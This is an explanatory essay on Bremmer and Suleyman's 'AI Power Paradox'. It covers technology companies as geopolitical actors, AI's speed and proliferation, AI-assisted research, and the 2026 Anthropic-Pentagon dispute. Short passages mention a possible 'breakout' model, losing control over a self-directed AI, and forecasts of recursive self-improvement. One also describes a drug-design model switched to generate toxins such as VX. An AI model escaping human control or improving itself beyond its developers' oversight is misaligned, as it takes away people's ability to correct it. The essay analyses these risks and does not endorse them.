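# Bremmer and Suleyman's "The AI Power Paradox": why AI was expected to escape state control and make technology companies geopolitical powers

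## The 2021 argument that technology companies act like states

In August 2023, the American magazine *Foreign Affairs* published *The AI Power Paradox*, an essay by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman. Its central claim is that AI creates problems for governments and, because it improves so quickly, makes those problems progressively harder to solve. Bremmer and Suleyman called this the AI power paradox. They also argued that the companies building AI are geopolitical actors, whose own decisions change power relations between countries, and that control over AI strengthens a "technopolar" order in which technology companies rival states.

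Bremmer is a political scientist who founded Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy. He headed it in 2023 and still runs it, along with the news outlet GZERO Media. He has grown more worried about AI since 2023. In August 2026, according to GZERO Media's *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (2026), he called the near-total absence of AI governance untenable and said he was increasingly convinced by those who want the US government to slow AI development.

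Suleyman had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and was leading a younger company, Inflection AI, when the essay was published in 2023. The essay recommends that governments include AI companies in making AI rules, so Suleyman was recommending a role for firms like his own. He is now chief executive of Microsoft's AI division. Abhijith M B (2026), in *Really, really nervous*, reported that he called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability even as Microsoft put AI agents into Windows.

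The claim about company power is older than the essay and is Bremmer's alone. He made it in "The Technopolar Moment", an article also published in *Foreign Affairs*, in October 2021. He wrote that the biggest technology companies exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space. How strong this claim is depends on which sense of sovereignty he meant.

### Legal authority and practical control

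The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* gives the core meaning of the word as supreme authority within a territory. Authority here means a right to command that others acknowledge as legitimate, not just the power to make people comply. In modern states, this right nearly always comes from a body of law. "Supreme" means that nobody inside the territory ranks higher, which distinguishes a sovereign from a police chief or a corporate executive. Externally, other states recognise the sovereign and have no right to interfere in how it governs.

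Bremmer follows the usual account in dating this arrangement to the Peace of Westphalia, the treaties that ended the Thirty Years War in 1648. Some historians and political scientists reject that date. Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, argued that the treaties had almost nothing to do with the "Westphalian" system, and that the rule against interfering in other states came from two eighteenth-century legal theorists, Emmerich de Vattel and Christian Wolff. The date matters little to Bremmer's case, but Krasner's wider point that states have broken the rules of sovereignty throughout its history matters more. He finds no golden age from which states could have declined, so their failure to control something today is weak evidence that they have lost control they once had.

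Krasner also separated four things that people mean by the word:

- a state's ability to control what crosses its borders;
- an accepted structure of authority inside the state, together with its ability to regulate behaviour there;
- freedom from outside authority;
- recognition by other states.

A country can have some of these without the rest. Zaire in the 1990s had little effective government, yet other states still recognised it. The first item concerns only control, since nobody disputes a state's right to manage its borders, even where it fails to do so.

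Bremmer's 2021 argument is best read as a claim about who in practice controls what happens in a domain that has become important, rather than about legal status. No state recognises Google as an equal, and a platform's terms of service bind its users only as far as some country's contract law allows. According to Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023), sovereignty in a technopolar order depends on control over data, algorithms and servers rather than on territory and military might. Bremmer and Suleyman conceded in 2023 that technology companies "may lack sovereignty in the traditional sense", and they opposed giving companies the rights of states.

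### How the argument runs

In *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order* (2021), a talk introducing the article, Bremmer said he had never regarded oil companies or banks as geopolitical actors because they operate in physical space, and therefore inside some government's territory. Technology companies, he argued, built the space they operate in. They own the data there, write the algorithms that select what people see, and set rules of conduct that nobody votes on. Bremmer told an interviewer in Marketplace's *Are tech companies influencing politics more than governments* (2021) that the people who make those rules answer to shareholders, if to anyone, and have no social contract with citizens.

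He also argued that societies depend on these companies. In an extract in Democracy Digest's *A 'Technopolar Moment'?*, he observed that the largest companies increasingly supply the full range of digital and physical products that a modern society needs. In China, for instance, Alibaba and Tencent dominate payments, social media, video streaming, online shopping and logistics. Governments also rely on private firms for cloud computing, telecommunications and, more and more, national security, so a company's choice about whom to serve can affect what a government can do for its citizens.

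Bremmer inferred from this control and dependence that the companies are actors in their own right. In a passage that his critic Daniel Drezner reprinted in *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing* (2022), he complained that most analysis of the rivalry between the United States and China treated technology companies as foot soldiers of their governments. He thought it was time to regard the biggest companies as similar to states, and he expected their power to grow because work, politics and war keep moving online.

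Bremmer's main evidence was the aftermath of 6 January 2021, when supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol. According to his own summary of the article, *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, Facebook and Twitter removed Trump from their platforms, and the payment and commerce companies PayPal, Stripe and Shopify cut him off. Amazon, Apple and Google banned Parler, a social network that the rioters had used. No government ordered any of this, which makes it good evidence that companies make political decisions of their own. Bremmer also called Congress and the judiciary powerless to respond, which was an overstatement. The House of Representatives impeached Trump within a week, and the courts later sent rioters to prison.

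Bremmer's second example was a Russian operation in 2020 that broke into US government agencies and companies, largely through software made by SolarWinds. He wrote that Microsoft, rather than the National Security Agency or the military's Cyber Command, first discovered the intruders and cut them off, but it was another private company, the security firm FireEye, that discovered the breach, in its own network. His point still holds, because the agencies responsible for catching such an operation learned of it from the private sector. But a company that finds spies in government computers is helping the state. Joel Mathis made a related objection in *Is Big Tech its own country?*, writing that technology companies can undermine governments but also strengthen them, as Amazon and Microsoft do by supplying services for US national security.

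Bremmer expected readers to object that powerful companies are nothing new. The East India Company, Exxon and the financier J. P. Morgan all had great geopolitical influence. He answered that they worked in physical space and through governments, which stayed at least nominally in charge, whereas technology companies steer events in a digital space they created. This answer fits Exxon better than it fits the East India Company, which had its own army and governed much of India. By most measures, the East India Company came closer to being a state than Facebook ever has. It also lost its powers to a state when the British Crown took over the government of India in 1858.

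### Three types of company, three futures

Political scientists sort governments into democracies, autocracies and hybrids. Bremmer wanted a similar classification for technology companies, because knowing that they all seek profit is not enough to predict how one of them will treat a government. He proposed three types in 2021, and in his talk he paired each with a possible future.

Globalist companies want states to leave them alone. They lobby to shape the rules they cannot avoid, and they try to dominate markets everywhere. Bremmer placed Apple and China's Tencent near this type. He thought that if the globalists prevailed, the United States and China would avoid a technological cold war, and Europe would gain influence because its regulators were the most likely to write good rules.

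National champions align with their home government and treat it as a partner, as the aircraft maker Lockheed did in the twentieth century. Microsoft leaned this way, Amazon did to a degree, and Google did a little. Huawei was the Chinese example. If this type prevailed, Beijing and Washington would both have brought their companies into line. The result would be the technological cold war that the globalists hoped to avoid, with every other country under pressure to pick a side.

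The techno-utopians are companies whose founders expect technology to make governments irrelevant. Bremmer named Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, as well as some of Elon Musk's work on space and some of Mark Zuckerberg's talk about the metaverse, a planned virtual world. China once had such a figure in Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, but its leaders did not want that model. In a techno-utopian future, private currencies might weaken central banks and end the dollar's role as the world's reserve currency. If companies did not uphold the social contract in their own spaces, nobody would.

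The sorting is loose, and Drezner's summary of the article gives Tencent as an example of a nationalist company. The futures also differ in how well they support the comparison with states. In the globalist and techno-utopian futures, companies displace governments, at least in digital space. In the future of national champions, governments win and companies prosper by serving them. Mathis read Bremmer as expecting something close to that, with technology companies becoming major players in the rivalry between the two powers. By 2025 Bremmer thought some of the techno-utopians had given up escaping the state and were trying to capture it, as he wrote in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*.

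### The reply that states still win

Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, answered within weeks in a *Foreign Policy* column, part of which appears in the Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021). He argued that companies exist on terms that governments set. Governments grant them limited liability and legal personhood, and the US government also grants platforms Section 230, the law that shields them from liability for what their users post. Governments can also withhold what companies need, as when Huawei ran short of chips because a government blocked the sales. In emergencies such as terrorist attacks, he added, people turn to their government rather than to a company like Apple, and in wars they fight for their government.

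Some of this criticism does not apply to Bremmer's argument, because he never said that companies hold legal authority. He did say that they have control, and the Huawei case challenges that claim because one of the largest technology firms in the world could not protect its supply of parts against a foreign government.

Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, wrote a year later and could cite more cases of states constraining companies. China's government had stepped in to stop the sale of TikTok to an American buyer, and an insider said it would rather see the company die than be sold. The US Commerce Department had restricted semiconductor dealings with China, against the interests of globalist firms such as Apple and Intel. A European commissioner had told Musk, just after he bought Twitter, that the company would follow European rules, and Musk had already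 endorsed the law in question, the Digital Services Act. Drezner remarked that Marxists speak of the state's dependence on capital, but capital also depends on the state. He thought the comparison of companies with states was absurd, though he did not deny that large companies have effects of their own in world politics. He recalled that Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had made an argument like the 2021 one about multinational corporations half a century earlier, and that decades of research then found that world politics had not been transformed.

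These cases all involve China, the United States or the European Union. Drezner describes Musk as trying not to anger any government he could not safely ignore, but a large company can safely ignore many governments. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that technology companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or AI models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. This is a possibility, not a recorded case, but none of Drezner's examples rules it out.

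Bremmer had already conceded much of the objection in 2021, when he wrote that corporations are creations of the state and that the servers, data centres, money and people behind digital space are all in territory where some government can enforce its laws. States therefore have ways to control companies, but he doubted whether they were able and willing to use them, and he expected the answer to vary by country. The two sides are so closer than their titles suggest. The evidence supports Bremmer's claim that companies are actors but gives much less support to his comparison of them with states. A government can restrict a technology company or break it up, and as Mathis pointed out, no company has yet done either to a government.

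Events in 2026 fit the same pattern. The Trump administration labelled the AI company Anthropic a national supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the US military could use its models, making it the first American firm to be so designated, according to Newman's *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (2026). In June the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's new model, Fable, and the company interpreted the order as requiring it to shut the model down, according to Ross Douthat's *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (The Straits Times, 2026). The shutdown was temporary, and a later version of Fable was on the market by November. Walt and Drezner would see state power in both orders. But the first dispute arose because a private company had tried to limit how an army used its product, and Newman takes such conflicts as proof that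 these firms are now geopolitical actors.

### What the 2023 essay added

In 2021 Bremmer attributed the power of technology companies to the digital space they had built. Two years later he and Suleyman argued that AI makes this power grow faster and extends it far beyond the digital world. Facebook's rules apply to people only while they use Facebook, but an AI model can work inside a hospital, an airline or a weapon, and the company that makes it decides what it can do and who may have it. Bremmer and Suleyman therefore predicted that a few private businesses would largely determine the course of AI for at least the next few years, whatever policymakers in Brussels or Washington did.

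This step enlarges the claim but weakens the older reasoning for it. Bremmer had argued that technology companies, unlike oil companies and banks, ruled a space outside any government's territory. Hospitals and airlines operate inside that territory, and states have regulated both for generations. To argue that governments would still fail to control the makers of AI, Bremmer and Suleyman needed a new reason, and they looked for one in the technology's complexity and the speed of its advance.

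## The properties of AI that were said to defeat state control

Bremmer and Suleyman's new reason for expecting AI to escape state control was its combination of properties. In *The AI power paradox*, they described AI as fast-improving and perhaps soon self-improving, useful for almost anything, cheap to copy, able to do harm with no obvious limit, and uncertain in its timing. They conceded that older technologies had some of these properties but argued that AI was the first to combine them all. They wrote that any one of these properties would strain the usual ways of governing technology, and that all of them together made those ways hopeless.

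Bremmer and Suleyman compared AI with earlier technologies. Cars and aircraft improve step by step through better hardware, and their worst failures are individual accidents. Nuclear weapons can destroy cities, but they are difficult and expensive to develop and store, and even harder to share in secret. *Building Blocks for AI Governance*, their restatement of the argument published by the IMF in December 2023, added that enriching uranium requires complex, expensive facilities, whereas making another copy of an AI model costs nothing. In their view, AI could do as much damage as a weapon and still spread as easily as a computer file.

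Suleyman's book undercuts the claim that AI is the first technology of this kind. *The Coming Wave*, published weeks after the essay, covers both AI and synthetic biology. A review from NDU Press (2025) lists the four features that he thinks make both hard to contain: they are general, evolve very fast, have asymmetric effects, and are increasingly autonomous. The book also uses the car and the bomb differently from the essay. In an extract reprinted by Rowe (2025), in *FROM THE PAGE*, Suleyman treats both as cases of inventors losing control, likening the designers of the bomb, who could not prevent a nuclear war, to Henry Ford, who could not prevent car crashes. A critical reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly noted that Suleyman counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies that spread across the world, and thought he overstated the threat from the next one. AI may still differ from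 earlier technologies in degree, depending on how strongly it has each property.

### Speed, and the essay's numbers

Bremmer and Suleyman called AI "hyper-evolutionary", and most of the essay's figures are meant to support that description. The main one is the growth in training compute, the number of calculations used to build a model. They wrote that it had grown tenfold every year for ten years, and that the best models of 2023 used five billion times as much as those of a decade earlier. The two claims roughly agree, since a five-billion-fold increase over ten years is about 9.3-fold a year.

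Both rates are about double what others have measured. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated in *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* (2024) that compute had grown at that pace since 2010. Epoch's later figure for language models is similar, at about fivefold a year since 2020. Over ten years, four- to fivefold annual growth compounds to a factor of about one million to ten million, so five billion is at least 500 times too high.

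The error seems to come from the starting point. At a meeting recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Series on Emerging Technology, U.S. Foreign Policy, and World Order*, Suleyman said his baseline was a program that DeepMind built in 2013 to play Atari video games, which took two petaflops, or two million billion calculations. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom a year earlier, took roughly 200 times as much, according to an estimate that OpenAI published in 2018. Growth from AlexNet to the same endpoint is about fivefold a year, which matches Epoch's figure.

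Even after the correction, AI's growth is fast compared with the essay's yardstick, Moore's Law. A doubling of computing power every two years gives only 32-fold growth in a decade. But Moore's Law describes what chips can do, while training compute also rises when a company buys more chips, so some of AI's faster growth comes from spending.

The forecasts about size have held up less well. Bremmer and Suleyman expected models with tens of trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, within a couple of years. They thought models with more than 100 trillion, roughly the number of synapses in a human brain, would be viable within five years, by August 2028. The leading companies no longer publish the sizes of their best models, so outsiders cannot check either forecast. Kimi K2, one of the largest open-weight models of 2025, had about one trillion parameters. Size was also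 already a poor guide to ability when the essay appeared. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, reported that a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on more text, beat one with 280 billion that had used the same computing power.

A better test of speed is what models can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures this with the time horizon, defined in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff time skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. It was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model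 capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. That is growth of about tenfold a year, the rate the essay wrongly gave for computing power.

The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, showed that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

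A more serious doubt is whether these tasks resemble real work, since they are self-contained and mostly have answers that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its employees judged none of the evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, he put the extrapolated horizon at 26.7 hours, which he said was 133 times OpenAI's real horizon. That would make the real horizon about 12 minutes, and he found it was growing much more slowly.

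Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt that a 27-hour horizon equals three days of a professional's job. They do less to weaken the premise that AI advances faster than governments can regulate it. On OpenAI's own delegated work, the success rate for tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months, and few legislatures write a technology law in that time.

### AI that helps to build AI

That success rate also bears on the boldest technical forecast. Bremmer and Suleyman thought developers would "soon" build systems able to improve themselves, and in the IMF article they wrote that AI might become the first technology able to do so. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Suleyman said no existing legal regime covered this capability.

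By late 2026 AI was doing a substantial share of AI research under human direction. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks, some of which would take a skilled person a few days. People still chose the priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. In a second report with the same main title, published in November, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them, up from 23% in March. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reported that the rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so the rise could reflect better choices about what to delegate as well as stronger models. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs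 but, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

None of this shows that research as a whole goes faster. METR tested whether it does at Anthropic, with unusual access to internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimates that progress on clearly defined tasks was 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributes most of the gain to AI assistance. The study had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the result as a sign that full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one, could be less than a year away. This extrapolation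 assumes that no bottleneck appears.

The 2023 forecast has therefore come true in a weaker form than the word "self-improving" suggests. AI speeds up the work of researchers, who remain in charge, and their companies spend heavily on it. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. This weaker form still matters for state control because it speeds up the AI development that regulators are trying to follow.

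### From dual use to omni-use

Bremmer and Suleyman argued that regulators cannot confine AI to a few known purposes, because almost all AI is "dual use", with both civilian and military applications. A system that drives cars can drive tanks, and one built to diagnose diseases might be able to create a disease. *Can we govern AI before it's too late?*, Bremmer's summary of the essay for GZERO Media, used "general purpose" alongside "dual use", perhaps because "dual use" alone seemed too narrow.

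In his book, Suleyman calls technologies such as AI "omni-use", meaning that they are so general that they serve almost any purpose. The term "dual use" suggests a line between civilian and military uses, which export officials can at least try to police. Omni-use technologies have no such line, so a control strict enough to stop the dangerous uses also stops many harmless ones, including uses nobody has yet thought of. Bremmer said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the same language models serve for vaccines and viruses, and for coding and hacking, so the dual-use argument that Washington had made against Huawei's 5G equipment would not work for them.

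An experiment that predates the essay shows how little separates the two kinds of use. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues took a program that designed medicines and penalised toxic molecules, and changed it to reward toxicity. In under six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The team made none of them. Generality makes the software hard to classify as safe or unsafe, but a dangerous use often needs more than software. Turning one of these designs into a weapon would still take chemicals, equipment and skill, all of which a state can watch.

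### Copying, leaks and distillation

The essay's main example of uncontrolled spread, or proliferation, was Llama-1, a language model from Meta. Meta announced it in late February 2023 and gave its weights, the trained parameters, only to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights, and Meta could not take them back. By July, Meta had released a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use. The leak showed that a company can lose control of a model, but most of the spread since then has come from companies that chose to publish their models.

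Efficiency gains help AI spread. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that three years after OpenAI released GPT-3, open-source teams had matched it with models less than one-sixtieth of its size. They gave no source, and the figure seems to overstate the gain. In its Llama paper, Meta claimed that a model about one-thirteenth the size of GPT-3 beat it on most tests. Bremmer and Suleyman were right, though, that models were becoming more efficient and that midrange ones would soon run on smartphones.

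Bremmer and Suleyman expected open versions of new models two or three years after the leading laboratories had built them, but the delay was shorter. Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that open models were two to four years behind. Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, in *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), measured lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025 Epoch put the average at about three months on an index that combines many tests. At the end of 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind. These lags are measured from a model's public release, and companies hold stronger models that they have not released, so open models are further behind the best models that exist.

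One reason for the short lag is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, so it doesn't need leaked or stolen weights. In March 2023 a Stanford University team did this for under $600, using the smallest Llama and 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, and got a system that followed instructions much as the OpenAI model did. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

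Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters cited a US official who said Washington regards it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In either case, a company that keeps its weights secret but sells access to its model is still exposed to distillation.

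### Harm without a cap, on no fixed date

Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that the damage from AI had no obvious cap and that a single malign or "breakout" model could wreak havoc. That potential for harm is what makes cheap copying alarming. According to *Four features of the coming wave that make containment challenging*, Suleyman called the underlying problem asymmetry in the book. Cheap, powerful tools shift power from defence to offence, so one engineered pathogen could start a pandemic.

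Of the harms the essay lists, lost jobs and biased decisions could be severe, but they build up over time and governments can respond while that happens. Only the weapons, the accidental wars and the loss of control over a self-directed AI fit the claim that the possible harm has no cap. No released model has caused a disaster on that scale since 2023, but this is weak evidence against the premise, because the models that people could freely copy in 2023 were much less capable than those of 2026.

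Bremmer and Suleyman expected misinformation first, autonomous warfare in the medium term and artificial general intelligence, AI that surpasses people at any task, further out. They wanted rules to cover all three from the start because nobody could date them. Specialists have since struggled to forecast even a single year. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By March, a new model with a time horizon of around 12 hours had convinced her that her forecasts were much too conservative, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR's November figure of 27 hours, on a different set of tasks, is close to the guess she had abandoned. Governments can still exert control under such uncertainty, as they do when they write building codes for earthquakes that nobody can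 date, but when progress is also fast, they may learn of a danger with little time left to act.

### Cheap copies, expensive frontier

Bremmer and Suleyman's case depends on the properties occurring together, but a single model seldom has them all. The newest models improve fastest and could do the most harm, but they are the hardest to copy because their weights sit in guarded data centres and building a rival is very expensive. Cottier and colleagues, in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Models that anyone can download are cheap because someone else has already paid to find out what works.

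*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explained why AI capabilities spread while the biggest spenders stay ahead. More efficient training lets more people afford a given level of capability (the access effect), but it also lets the biggest spenders build more capable models with the same money (the performance effect). Distillation does not close the gap, because an imitator needs a stronger model to learn from. AI-assisted research may widen it, since the companies with the most computing power can run the most agents.

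Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that a few firms might keep their lead or a crowd of smaller ones might overtake them, and that governments would be left out either way. But the two cases pose different problems for a state. It can give orders to a handful of frontier companies, which have addresses, staff and data centres, but it has no one to give orders to once a capability has spread to open-weight models. A government that wants to keep a dangerous capability from spreading has to act while only those companies have it. If open-weight models lag by a few months, the government has to know what the companies have built before they release it.

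## How AI gives companies power that states lack

According to *The AI Power Paradox*, a handful of companies outside China control what AI models can do and who can use them, how, and where. Much of this control comes from how companies sell AI. Most customers of a frontier AI company send requests to servers that the company runs or has approved, and get answers back. They never receive the model itself, whereas an aircraft maker's customers receive the aircraft.

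This arrangement lets the company make rules and enforce them. It trains the model to refuse some requests, closes accounts, excludes whole countries, sets conditions of use in contracts, and chooses which clouds and networks may run the model. It can change these rules later, and a hospital or an army that has built the model into its work then has to adapt. The maker of an open-weight model gives up most of this control on release. It chooses the model's starting abilities, but anyone with the skill can retrain the model to change them.

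Bremmer and Suleyman added that the companies guard their computing power and algorithms so closely that only they understand most of what they are building. Segal agrees that the leading laboratories understand the technology better than regulators do. He warns that a breakthrough might catch governments unprepared, or that governments might rely on systems without knowing their weaknesses. A state can reduce this disadvantage by hiring specialists and testing models before release, but it first has to know what to look for.

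The companies know more partly because they pay for most of the work. Segal reports that the US government put about $3.3 billion into nondefence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The private figure is about 33 times larger, but the two cover different years, the government figure leaves out military research, and the private one is not limited to research. Public money drove nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, so the US government began as their sponsor, whereas it is mostly a customer for frontier AI.

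Most countries are in a weaker position than the United States. Bremmer and Suleyman expected these countries' access to frontier AI to depend on their relations with a few companies and powerful states. According to Segal, in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's computing performance in clusters of AI chips and China had 15%, which left about a tenth for all other countries. Their governments have few alternatives if an American company refuses to serve them. But the company shares this power with the US government, which decided in June 2026 that foreigners should lose access to Anthropic's Fable.

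### Concentration or spread

Bremmer and Suleyman expected AI to develop "outside government" whether a few firms kept their lead or many smaller players overtook them. But only a lasting lead makes companies sovereign, even in Bremmer's loose sense of having practical control over a domain, because that control requires the ability to keep others out or make them follow the company's rules. If AI spreads to many small developers, none of them can do this, since a user who dislikes one developer's rules can download another model. Meta, for example, could not control who ran Llama once the weights were public. Large companies would then lose control of AI along with states, which would be evidence against the essay's claim that technologists will "exercise authority" over it.

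Both outcomes have partly come true, since open-weight models follow the leading companies' models within months. A company therefore has exclusive hold of any one capability only briefly, and must keep building better models to stay powerful. A state, by contrast, keeps its authority over its territory even when a neighbour catches up with its technology.

Bremmer and Suleyman made an exception for China, which they said had integrated its technology companies into the state. They gave the exception only one sentence, but it complicates their explanation. If AI's speed and complexity put it beyond government control, Chinese officials should struggle as much as American ones. If they struggle less, part of the reason must be what each government can and will do to its companies. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Jack Ma's payments company,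 two days before trading was due to start. An American regulator would have found that much harder, for legal and political reasons unrelated to the technology.

The exception also applies only where a few companies control the technology. Beijing can discipline Alibaba but cannot recall an open-weight model that the company has already published.

### Bremmer's revision of 2025

Bremmer returned to the subject in May 2025 with "The Technopolar Paradox", also in *Foreign Affairs*. His summary of the article opens with Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In Bremmer's account, SpaceX sent terminals to Ukraine within days of the Russian invasion in 2022 and kept the country online. Months later, Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea so it could attack Russian naval targets with submarine drones. Musk refused because he feared escalation, and Bremmer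 says even the Pentagon could not change his mind.

The main part of this account agrees with the public record. Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near Crimea during the attack. He corrected this in September 2023, saying that coverage there had never been on and that Musk had refused a request to enable it. The detail about the Pentagon is less well supported, and Bremmer's summary gives no source for it. Musk said the same month that American sanctions barred Starlink from serving Crimea without government approval, and that he would have switched it on if the president had ordered him to, but received no such order.

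Musk's refusal affected a military operation, and Ukraine had no other supplier, which is good evidence that a company can be a geopolitical actor. It is weaker evidence that the company was beyond its own government's control, since Washington does not seem to have tried to overrule him. His power came from owning a satellite network that an army needed and could not replace, rather than from AI. An AI company could be in the same position if an army came to depend on its model.

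Bremmer also concluded that none of the three futures he had sketched in 2021 had fully come about. China's state dominated its technology companies. In the United States, a few companies and their leaders were gaining influence over public policy as well as digital space, which he called a fusion of state and technology power. Europe wanted digital sovereignty but lacked the companies to achieve it, and much of the global South was being drawn towards the Chinese or the American model.

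He argues that technologies such as AI cannot reach full scale without state support, and that rivalry between great powers makes an alliance with Washington more valuable. Some technology leaders had also become hostile to democracy. Musk spent nearly $300 million helping Donald Trump win the 2024 election, and then received wide authority over the federal government while keeping his companies.

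This changes the 2023 argument a good deal. Bremmer and Suleyman had expected AI to develop outside government, but its makers came to need government so much that some tried to take it over. That seriously endangers democracy, but it doesn't fit well with the idea of companies as sovereigns. The alliance also proved easy to break. Musk left the government at the end of May 2025, and within a week Trump was threatening to cancel the federal contracts of Musk's companies.

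Depending on technology companies can also make a government reluctant to use its powers over them. In *Digital Empires* (2023), the legal scholar Anu Bradford explained this by describing governments as fighting on two fronts, against each other and against technology companies. A government that needs its companies to compete with a foreign rival has a reason to go easy on them at home. Bremmer and Suleyman noticed the same incentive, writing that Washington and Beijing both saw AI as a contest with one winner, in which pausing would amount to disarming alone. But a government can overcome this reluctance when it decides that a company has become an obstacle.

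### Anthropic against the Pentagon

That happened in February 2026. The previous July, the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Pentagon reportedly used Anthropic's Claude more than any other frontier model, for work including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. US forces reportedly used it in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. When Anthropic asked how the military was using Claude, officials began to worry that the company might try to restrict its use.

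Anthropic was willing to loosen its rules for the Pentagon, but refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was too unreliable to power them.

The immediate stakes were small, because the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in autonomous weapons. The disagreement was about who sets the limits, since a supplier's contract had imposed one that lawmakers had not. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service noted that Congress had passed no law on the Pentagon's use of AI models.

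Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses a later court opinion to trace the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept the term. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He made the formal finding on 3 March. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

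Hegseth had issued two designations under different laws, so Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck one down, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company. But the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

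On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model doing work the military considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

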